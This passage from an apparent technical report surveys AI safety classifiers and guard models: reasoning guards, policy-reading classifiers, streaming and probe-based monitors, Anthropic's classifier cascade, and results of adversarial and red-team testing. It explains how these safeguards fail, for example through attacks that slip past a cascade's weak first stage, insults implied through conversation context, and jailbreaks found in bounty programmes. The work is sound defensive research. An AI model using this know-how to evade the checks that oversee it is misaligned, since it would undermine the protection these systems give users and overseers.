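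Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox's guard model with and without written reasoning in its training examples. Including the reasoning raised F1 from 81.8% to 85.7% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests and replies, and from 81.6% to 86.0% on the replies in another public set, Aegis 2.0. On Roblox's own test set, it lowered F1 from 82.3% to 79.6%. The researchers suspect that explicit reasoning helps less when violations are straightforward.

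The main drawback of this design is that it is slow and expensive to run. Roblox's model has 8 billion parameters and took about 870 milliseconds to process 770 tokens and generate 20, even with software built for fast serving. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen messages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the chatbot by about 25%.

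General guard models can also lack specialist vocabulary. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help with misrepresentation. The researchers built training prompts around 2,646 financial, medical and legal terms. On their specialist test set, their guard model beat WildGuard, a general one, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. They built the test prompts in much the same way as the training prompts, which probably favoured their model.

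### A classifier that reads the policy at run time

A conventional classifier never receives the policy behind its training labels. It infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take the policy as an input instead. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download and run them. The operator supplies a written policy and the content to judge, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, test it on some examples and revise the wording the same day.

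The models are a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and becomes more likely to give the ones that earn a reward. Safety Reasoner labelled content under a policy and earned a reward when its label matched a human expert's.

OpenAI recommends the approach for harms that change quickly, for subtle subjects that small classifiers handle poorly, and for operators with too few examples to train on. It also suits cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. But OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can perform better, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. OpenAI gives no figures for this comparison, and its published tests compare gpt-oss-safeguard only with other language models.

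OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports those tests. In the hardest one, each model judged content under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% |
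| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking (general-purpose) | 43.2% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% |

The figures in the middle column look low partly because the scoring is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would be right on all five only 47% of the time. The extra training helped much more on this test than on the 2022 set, where the larger model gained 2.5 points.

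In a small outside test, *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a policy with Llama Guard's 14 harm categories and found it stronger than Llama Guard against jailbreaks. It was weaker than the paper's own model, a chatbot trained to draft an answer and check it before replying.

This design is slow and needs a lot of computation. In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computation. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to select the content Safety Reasoner will check, and sometimes lets a reply proceed while the check is still running. The written reasoning can also contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. A reviewer can use it to look for rules the model misunderstood, but can't assume it accurately describes how the model reached its verdict.

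Other developers have built guard models that accept different safety policies. *GSPR* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning with a policy that varies from prompt to prompt, and reports that its model uses fewer reasoning tokens than the competing models it tested.

Putting a policy in the input doesn't guarantee that a model can apply it. Roblox's guard model receives its list of categories at run time and reached an F1 of 79.6% on Roblox's own test set. When Nandwana and colleagues removed the machine-written examples from its training data, F1 fell to 20.3%. Much of the model's performance on Roblox's policy therefore came from training on that policy, which weakens the claim that it adapts to new ones. It did better on other unfamiliar material, with an F1 of 79.1% on ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts absent from its training data.

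### A streaming classifier that scores each token

An operator that checks a reply only once it is complete either makes the user wait or shows text that it may have to withdraw. A streaming classifier avoids this wait by producing a score after every token. Sharma and colleagues describe a version that is a language model with an added layer, which estimates from the text so far the chance that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to process the whole reply again for each new token.

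Such a classifier is difficult to train because each label applies to a complete reply. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, but only one goes on to explain how to make a toxin. The shared paragraph gets the label "harmful" in one reply and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training penalises the classifier at every token for departing from the reply's label, so its score for the shared paragraph drifts towards 0.5.

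Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by training on the highest score so far instead of the current one. This matches how the classifier is used, where a single high score ends the reply. However, only the highest-scoring token then contributes to learning, which can make training unstable, so they suggest starting with separate scores for each token and gradually shifting to the maximum.

A streaming classifier cannot take back text the user has already read. Its protection also depends on the software that acts on its scores. When outside testers attacked an early version of Anthropic's system, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Longer replies are also more likely to be cut off by mistake, because every token can trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, a harmless 500-token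 reply would have about a 5% chance of being cut off. Scores on neighbouring tokens are usually similar, so the real risk grows more slowly with length.

A streaming classifier needs more computation when it reads the conversation as well as the reply. Anthropic's first system used a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 for the user's input and a smaller model for the reply. The exchange classifier that replaced them runs a Haiku-sized model over the reply too, so it needed 50% more computation.

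### A linear probe on the chatbot's activations

A chatbot has to process the conversation anyway, and its activations already contain a lot of information about what the text means. A linear probe uses these numbers directly. At each token t, it computes

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ converts this total, called a logit, into a score between 0 and 1. For example, with two activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, the logit is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. BERT's classification layer does much the same calculation, but here the chatbot itself serves as the encoder.

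A real probe uses far more activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every activation needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In their tests, probes on all layers let fewer attacks through than probes on only some layers.

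A single token can get a misleadingly high score, so Anthropic smooths the scores with a running average. In the version that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested, the average after each token is half the new score plus half the previous average. If one token scores 0.9 and its neighbours score 0, the average peaks at 0.45. If five tokens in a row score 0.9, it reaches 0.87. A simple average over the whole input worked worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a dangerous sentence in a long document barely changes the average.

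Cunningham and colleagues found another way to handle the harmless opening of a harmful reply. During training, they smooth the logits over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed logit. Positions that the probe scores as harmless have low logits and get almost no weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening paragraph as safe. If the probe gives part of a harmless reply a high score for harm, that position gets a large weight and training strongly corrects the error. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

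The researchers tested the resulting probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It stopped almost as many attacks as a separate classifier made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, and more than a smaller separate classifier. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers trained the probe on scores from a larger classifier, although ordinary safe and unsafe labels worked about as well.

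An intermediate design retrains a copy of the chatbot's last layer as a classifier and reuses the computations of all the earlier layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the chatbot's computation. They estimate that the retrained layer would add about 4%, but call this figure illustrative because the chatbot's details are confidential.

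A probe needs access to the chatbot's activations. As Chen points out, it can't screen a prompt before the chatbot processes it, or protect a chatbot that an operator rents from another company. Its weights also fit only one model, so a new chatbot needs a new probe.

It isn't clear how well a probe alone would resist attackers who know about it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues noted in 2025 that a probe could be less robust under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic's later tests with human attackers don't settle the question because they covered a complete system with a second classifier.

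### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and a more expensive one on a small part of it. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works as follows:

1. **Score everything.** While the chatbot processes a conversation and writes its reply, a linear probe computes a score from its activations.
2. **Escalate suspicious exchanges.** If the score exceeds a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Otherwise, the second classifier doesn't run.
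3. **Combine the evidence.** The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the second classifier's.
4. **Decide.** If the result exceeds a second threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the reply continues.

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 3, which marks the exchange as strongly suspicious, but the second classifier gives −4. The combined logit is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so the exchange would pass if the final threshold were 0.

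The third step still uses the probe's score because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the second classifier. Their scores on attempted attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights for these comparisons on the test data, which inflates the result, but probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well.

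In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of those escalated. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges, unlike the first tier of OpenAI's check for Astra, which looks only for a topic.

### What the cost figures compare

Anthropic's cost figures use several different baselines:

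| Published figure | System | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% more computation | First generation, with separate input and output classifiers | The chatbot without classifiers |
| About 1% more computation | Final cascade | Claude Opus 4.0 without classifiers |
| 40 times cheaper | Final cascade | One exchange classifier that checks all traffic |
| 8 times cheaper | Final cascade | An earlier cascade of two separate classifiers |

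The first two figures are shares of the chatbot's own cost, so they depend on which chatbot is used. Anthropic estimated the 1% figure for Opus 4.0, but the December test used the system with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet costs less to use, so the same safeguards would probably be a larger share of its cost.

The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier. If the first-generation design uses 100 units of compute, the exchange classifier uses 150 and the final cascade uses 3.5, so the reduction from the first generation is about 29-fold.

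### What escalation saves and what it can lose

The average cost of a two-stage cascade is

average cost = cost of stage 1 + share escalated × cost of stage 2

Suppose the stronger classifier uses 30 units of compute per exchange. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much, or 10 units, and escalated about 10% of traffic.

| First stage | Share escalated | Average cost |
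|---|---|---|
| None | Everything goes to the stronger classifier | 30 |
| Classifier that costs 10 | 10% | 10 + 0.10 × 30 = 13 |
| Classifier that costs 10 | 67% | 10 + 0.67 × 30 = about 30 |
| Probe that costs almost nothing | 5.5% | 0.055 × 30 = 1.65 |

In the second row, the first stage uses 10 of the 13 units of compute, or 77%, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Replacing this classifier with a probe reduces the average from 13 units to 1.65, in line with the eightfold reduction they report. The third row is the break-even point, where the cascade uses as much compute as checking everything with the stronger classifier.

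Only part of Anthropic's compute savings came from using a cascade. Its earlier cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the updated second-stage classifier would have used three times less even without a first stage. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 in the table (30 / 13). The table's compute figures are approximate, which may explain the difference.

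A cascade may save no time if its first stage is slow. Chen built one in which a conventional classifier on an ordinary processor handled about 95% of queries and sent the rest to a larger model on a specialised chip. The average query took 41.6 milliseconds, and the first stage took about 39. The larger model's own computation took only 21.8 milliseconds, though that figure leaves out some of the overhead of a live service. The cascade mainly reduced the use of the specialised chip.

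The first stage of a cascade also limits how many unsafe exchanges the system can catch. Suppose 1,000 exchanges are unsafe, the first stage escalates 950 of them and the second flags 90% of those. The system catches 855, a recall of 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise recall only to 95%, because the other 50 exchanges never reach it. A streaming probe scores the exchange repeatedly, so a missed prompt may still trigger a check once the chatbot begins to answer. But if the probe's score stays below the threshold for the whole exchange, the stronger classifier never checks it.

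Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this design, because an attack that reliably gets past the weak classifier never reaches the strong one. On a fixed set of test messages, some of their cascades slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone, because the weak classifier filtered out some messages that the strong one would have wrongly flagged. They caution that this advantage may disappear when people search for attacks that the weak classifier misses.

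The operator can reduce first-stage misses by lowering the first threshold, which increases the share escalated. With the 10-unit classifier, doubling that share from 10% to 20% raises average compute from 13 units to 16. With the probe, doubling it from 5.5% to 11% raises average compute from 1.65 units to 3.3, so an operator with a probe can set a much more cautious threshold and still use less compute than with the classifier.

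## Unsafe messages that get through: error rates on adversarial input

An adversarial input is a message that someone writes to get past a classifier or to draw an unsafe reply from a chatbot. A classifier's miss rate on ordinary messages is a poor predictor of its miss rate on adversarial ones, because the sender can keep changing a message until it works. Two experiments, from 2019 and 2020, compared classifiers with and without training on adversarial messages while keeping most other conditions the same. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover much stronger classifiers, but they usually compare systems that differ in several ways.

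### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan and colleagues took the title of their 2019 paper from a method for writing secure software, in which people build a program, look for its weaknesses and repair it. They applied the method to a classifier of offensive messages:

1. **Build.** The researchers trained a BERT-based classifier on Wikipedia comments. This was the baseline.
2. **Break.** Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive and tried to get the classifier to mark them as safe. A worker could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each, and saw the classifier's verdict after every try. The points had no monetary value.
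3. **Fix.** Once 1,000 messages had got through, the researchers retrained the classifier on 800 of them, along with the Wikipedia comments and the messages from earlier rounds. They kept 100 for tuning and 100 for testing.
4. **Repeat.** From the second round on, a message had to get past both the baseline and the latest retrained classifier.

The team ran three rounds. It also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, and trained a second series of classifiers on those messages. Both series had the same design and the same amount of new data, so any difference between them should come from how the workers wrote.

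Workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the third round, the latest classifier flagged 81% of the messages workers submitted, while the baseline flagged 17% of them.

The researchers then tested the final classifiers on messages they had held back. The table gives the F1 on offensive messages.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
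|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only (baseline) | 83.3% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Wikipedia and 3 rounds of ordinary messages | 82.1% | 88.0% | 41.8% |
| Wikipedia and 3 rounds of adversarial messages | 78.0% | 83.7% | 67.6% |

Adversarial training raised F1 on adversarial messages by about 26 points compared with ordinary training. The adversarially trained classifier scored lower on the other two tests because it flagged more harmless messages, although it also missed fewer offensive ones.

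F1 hides how many messages got through. The miss rates on the adversarial test messages, calculated from the recall figures in the paper's appendix, were:

| Test messages | Missed after ordinary training | Missed after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 42% | 14% |
| Round 2 | 80% | 41% |
| Round 3 | 92% | 50% |
| All rounds | 71% | 35% |

Each round's figure is based on only 100 offensive messages and could be off by up to about ten points, but the messages clearly got harder each round, because the workers had to beat a better classifier. Even the best classifier missed half of the messages from round 3, which the workers had written to beat the version before it. Nobody ran a fourth round of single messages against the final version, so its miss rate on single messages written to beat it is unknown.

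Annotators compared 100 ordinary messages with 100 from the first adversarial round, without knowing how the messages had been collected. The adversarial messages had less profanity but more often contained negation (23% compared with 12%) or figurative language (19% compared with 11%), or required knowledge of the world (14% compared with 8%). One used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Such a message contains few of the features that a classifier would learn from training mainly on swearing and direct insults.

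### Why the baseline scored 0

Dinan and colleagues included an adversarial message in their collection only if the baseline had marked it as safe. The baseline was therefore certain to miss every one, which is why its F1 on these messages is 0.

The retrained classifiers had the same problem. The version trained on round 1 caught 70% of that round's test messages, none from round 2 and 22% from round 3. It caught none from round 2 because workers in that round had to write messages that it missed. In round 3 they had to write messages that its successor missed, and the older version caught some of those.

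The workers' submissions are a better measure of how the baseline did under attack. In the first round, it missed 74.3% of them. The 25.7% it flagged never reached the test set, so its miss rate on that set is 100%. On offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, it missed 42%, and on Wikipedia comments it missed about 18%. The same classifier's miss rate therefore ranges from about 18% to 100%, depending on how the messages were chosen.

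This selection also affects the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training. The classifier trained on ordinary messages had the same design and Wikipedia data as the baseline, so it probably shared some of the weaknesses the workers had found. The adversarially trained classifier had learned from messages collected in the same way as the test messages, so its lead might be much smaller against a different kind of attack.

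### Attacks that use the conversation

In a further round, Dinan and colleagues instead showed workers part of a friendly conversation between two strangers and asked them to write an offensive reply that would get past both the baseline and the best retrained classifier. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, even though this was the strongest classifier the workers had faced.

The classifier had been trained only on single messages, and the workers could now imply an insult instead of stating it. In one conversation, a speaker says they sometimes cook but prefer to read, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count. Such replies averaged 37 characters, compared with 46 for round 3 messages, because the conversation supplied much of the meaning.

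The gain in F1 from 59.0% to 66.4% mentioned earlier came from marking the conversation and the reply as separate segments. When the two ran together as one text, F1 rose about half as much, from 56.8% to 60.5%. A classifier with even the best of these scores still makes many errors.

### Provoking a chatbot instead of a classifier

People who attack a chatbot usually want an unsafe reply, and their own messages may be harmless. In 2020, Xu and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers try to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot over 14-message conversations. The crowdworkers labeled the replies, and three other annotators later checked those labels.

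The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and about 79,000 messages. About 40% of the messages are unsafe, and a third of those came from the chatbots, so roughly one chatbot reply in four is unsafe.

The researchers trained new classifiers with and without this data. The table gives the classifiers' F1 on unsafe messages in two tests, one of the adversarial messages from 2019 and one of conversations from the new dataset.

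| Classifier | 2019 adversarial messages | 2020 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, earlier data | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| 622 million parameters, earlier data | 85.9% | 60.7% |
| 622 million parameters, new data added, message read alone | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| 622 million parameters, new data added, message read in its conversation | 83.9% | 80.8% |

The "earlier data" included the adversarial messages from 2019. Classifiers trained on it did well on other messages of that kind but much worse on provoked conversations, so resistance to one type of attack carried over only partly to another. A larger model scored more than 5 points higher on the older test but no higher on the newer one.

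Adding the new data raised F1 on the new conversations by about 20 points. Most of that gain came from training on provoked conversations, since a classifier that read each message alone already reached 78.3%. Giving the classifier the conversation as context added 2.5 points. As in 2019, the best classifier was the only one trained on data from the same source as the test, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

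F1 in this test covers the workers' messages as well as the chatbots' replies. To measure what a user would see, the researchers put the classifiers into a two-stage system that changes the subject when a classifier flags either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. They ran it on 180 conversations in which people had provoked various chatbots, and three people judged each response. According to Xu and colleagues' notes on the released data, these judges rated only the last reply of each conversation.

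| Classifier beside the chatbot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% |
| New classifier trained on earlier data | 87.2% |
| New classifier trained on provoked conversations as well | 94.4% |

The last two rows represent 23 and 10 unacceptable replies out of 180. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few conversations, the best system's true share of unacceptable replies could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

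These percentages describe the chatbot and classifier together. The unguarded chatbot already gave an acceptable reply in 99 of the 180 conversations, so only the other 81 tested whether the classifier could prevent a bad one. If every change of subject counted as acceptable, the best classifier missed 10 of the 81 (about 12%), and the one trained on earlier data missed 23 (about 28%).

A system could score 100% on this test by changing the subject every time, but the best classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies in ordinary conversations. Baked-in safety, which needs no classifier when the chatbot runs, reached 78.3% at best on the same 180 conversations.

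### Fixed test sets and testers who adapt

Xu and colleagues collected their data from workers who could adapt, but compared their systems on a fixed set of conversations, so every system faced the same attacks. If each system had faced its own group of workers, a difference in results might have come from the workers rather than the systems.

The workers got better at provoking unsafe replies with practice. The odds that a chatbot's reply was unsafe rose by about 15% with each message in a conversation, probably because the worker was learning that chatbot's weaknesses. They rose by about another 4% with each task the worker had already done. Workers who returned for more tasks had also been more successful in their first, so the remaining workers became stronger as a group over time. A chatbot tested late in such a programme would therefore face better attackers than one tested early.

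A low miss rate on a fixed set of test messages doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will fail. A person whose message is blocked might rephrase it and try again, but the messages in a fixed set don't change in response to the classifier. If a classifier misses 5% of attacks and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance could be higher if the attacker learns from failures, or lower if the classifier blocks all variants of the same idea.

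A new classifier can also look better than it is when tested on old attacks. The baseline failed every message in the 2019 test set because workers had chosen messages that it misclassified. No one has yet searched for a later classifier's weaknesses in this way.

Testers who adapt their attacks can find those weaknesses. Their results depend on their skill, the hours they spend and how much they are paid for success, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The test produces a count of successful attacks or the time needed to find one, and neither can be converted into a miss rate for ordinary traffic. If the testers find nothing, the classifier may be strong, or they may have lacked the skill or time.

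Xu and colleagues had people, not a classifier, judge the replies. They did so because a two-stage system will appear perfect if the judge is the same classifier that guards the chatbot, since that classifier has already removed every reply it would flag.

### Guard models on public and unseen prompts

Most published scores for current guard models come from fixed public test sets. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these models and introduces a new one, which handles images, video and audio as well as text. The table gives average F1 scores on text, using nine test sets for prompts and a smaller number for replies.

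| Guard model | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 77.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), loose | 84.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (3 billion) | 83.8% | 75.3% |

Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but scored lower on both tasks. The two Qwen3Guard rows describe the same model. The strict version counts its "controversial" label as unsafe and the loose version counts it as safe, so the strict version can only have fewer misses and more false alarms. The strict version scored 7 points lower than the loose version on prompts and 2 points higher on replies.

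F1 combines misses with false alarms, so the miss rate can't be calculated from these scores alone. An average F1 of 84.2% could mean an average miss rate anywhere from 0% to 27%. Llama Guard 4's score on prompts could mean a miss rate as high as 54%. Operators who worry mainly about misses also need the recall figures.

The averages also depend on the choice of test sets. WildGuard averaged 77.1% on prompts in this comparison but 84.2% in Choi and colleagues' tests, which used six public sets. Llama Guard 3 averaged 67.7% in this comparison and 78.9% in theirs, an 11-point difference that is larger than the gap between many competing models.

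Public tests may also overstate how well a guard model handles new messages. Anyone can download the test prompts, so the prompts or close copies may end up in a developer's training data, a problem known as contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models from seven organisations, including versions of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause.

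Such a drop alone doesn't prove contamination, because the new prompts may be harder or may cover subjects that a model's policy treats differently. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need new prompts that match the public ones in subject and difficulty.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for protectai-v2, a detector with 184 million parameters. The detector's F1 was 100% on a test that overlapped with public data and 0% on 200 unseen prompts. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the two tests may have measured different tasks. *GuardNet* is about detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions, while the second test measured recall on harmful content. A detector that has learned to recognise these attacks may not flag a harmful request in plain words.

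### Specialist subjects, other languages and long conversations

Choi and colleagues compared ExpGuard with many other tools on their own financial, medical and legal prompts and on public test sets. The table gives the F1 scores on prompts.

| Tool | Average on six public test sets | Specialist prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 36.7% | 0.5% |
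| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 68.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| ExpGuard | 85.7% | 93.3% |

The scores near zero mostly reflect a difference in policy. The specialist test counts fraud and unqualified professional advice as harmful, while Perspective detects toxic comments. OpenAI's 2022 categories don't include fraud or professional advice either. A tool that lets through a polite question about disguising losses may be applying its own policy correctly, but an operator who relies on it still gets no protection from such requests.

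ShieldGemma's drop on specialist prompts is harder to dismiss because the model scored 68.4% on the public sets. WildGuard did as well on specialist prompts as on public ones, but it did worse on replies, with an F1 of 77.4% overall and 62.8% in medicine.

Three language models labeled each item in the specialist test by vote. Several co-authors who have worked in banking then checked the financial part, and their labels agreed closely with the models' (kappa of 0.89 for prompts). Nobody with similar expertise checked the medical and legal parts, so errors shared by all three models could remain there.

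Choi and colleagues also used automated jailbreak methods to disguise the prompts and measured how many the guard models still caught. Some models, including Llama Guard 3, caught more of the specialist prompts when they were disguised. The researchers suspect that these models missed the harm in the original wording and flagged the disguised version because of its odd form. A guard model can therefore detect jailbreaks at a high rate and still miss many undisguised harmful requests.

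The researchers then retrained ExpGuard with 270 additional jailbreak prompts from the specialist subjects, and it outperformed all the other models. One of the four attack methods in the test had also produced the 270 training prompts, so part of the gain may be specific to that method. The 2019 and 2020 experiments had the same limitation.

Other languages and long conversations are harder to assess. The ExpGuard data is all in English, and Choi and colleagues leave other languages to later work. Its specialist test contains only single prompts and prompt-reply pairs, so its scores don't cover harm that develops over many messages. Xu and colleagues found that unsafe replies became steadily more common during their 14-message conversations, so a miss rate measured on single prompts may not hold for a longer exchange.

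### Testing the first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers with fixed prompts and with red-teamers, people invited to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers could adapt their attacks as they looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because someone trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps.

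Anthropic's announcement of the first system describes tests of more than one version. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found one. However, Anthropic considered the prototype impractical to deploy because it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation.

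Anthropic then tested an updated version on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that it had generated automatically. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so about one in twenty of the prompts that the chatbot alone would have answered still worked.

The 4.4% success rate is specific to this collection of prompts, which included many of the most effective known attacks and some aimed at classifiers. However, none of the prompts could be revised after a refusal.

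For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

The number of successes in the demo depends heavily on whether success means a universal jailbreak (there was one) or a single detailed answer (there were hundreds). Nearly 14,000 people tried the demo, and 339 of them got past at least one question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on it in total.

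The demo was easier to break than a live product for two reasons. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live service it could retrain them and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

### Testing the second generation

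Cunningham and colleagues used a less demanding definition of success to compare four systems. Red-teamers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models judged the answers using a scoring guide, and an answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

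| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Earlier cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final cascade has the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final cascade had been exactly as vulnerable as the first system in the table, its red-teamers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming queries are independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The difference between the final cascade and the two systems above it could easily be due to chance.

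Cunningham and colleagues also report that the shortest time needed to find a high-risk vulnerability was longest for the final cascade, at 30 hours. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final cascade had only one such attack, and the shortest of 13 times is likely to be lower than a single time. The average for the earlier cascade was 33 hours, close to the final cascade's 30.

Conditions also changed between the tests. The four systems guarded different Claude models, though the researchers believe this had little effect. For the tests of both cascades, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave the red-teamers sample questions with scoring guides. The higher reward and extra guidance should have made successful attacks more likely, so they probably don't explain the lower rates.

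The researchers compared their probe designs on a fixed test set of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The best probe, used alone, let through about 1.4% of attacks. The test set included only exchanges from people whose work had never entered the training data, which reduces the risk of contamination. But those people had been attacking other systems and could not respond to the new probe's decisions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may fit their classifiers to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular testing by people as well.

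The result for the earlier cascade also depended on who tested it. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

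## Harmless messages that get flagged

A developer can stop more attacks by making a classifier flag more messages, but some of the extra flagged messages will be harmless. Harmless messages far outnumber unsafe ones on most chatbots, so even a small false-alarm rate affects many users. The remedy depends on the cause, which may be a misleading word, biased labels, an ambiguous request or the operator's caution.

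### Words that outweigh their context

The crudest classifier is a list of banned words. In 2020, Xu and colleagues used two such lists to block words in a chatbot's replies, and warned that some of the words would be harmless in some contexts. The lists also did little for safety, because the chatbot could still compose offensive replies from permitted words. A trained classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies to Reddit conversations when no list was used, and 9.1% or 7.9% with a list, depending on which one.

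Trained classifiers can make the same mistake, though it is harder to notice. If "kill" appears mostly in threats in the training data, a classifier may give the word so much weight that it flags "How do I kill a frozen program?" An encoder can use the words around "kill", but it learns to do so only if its training data includes harmless uses of the word.

Developers test for false alarms with over-refusal benchmarks, sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. Since every prompt is harmless, the share that a classifier flags is its false-alarm rate on the benchmark. This rate will usually be much higher than on ordinary traffic, because the prompts are deliberately difficult. A classifier that never flags anything gets a perfect score, so the result means little without a miss rate at the same threshold.

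### Dialect and identity terms

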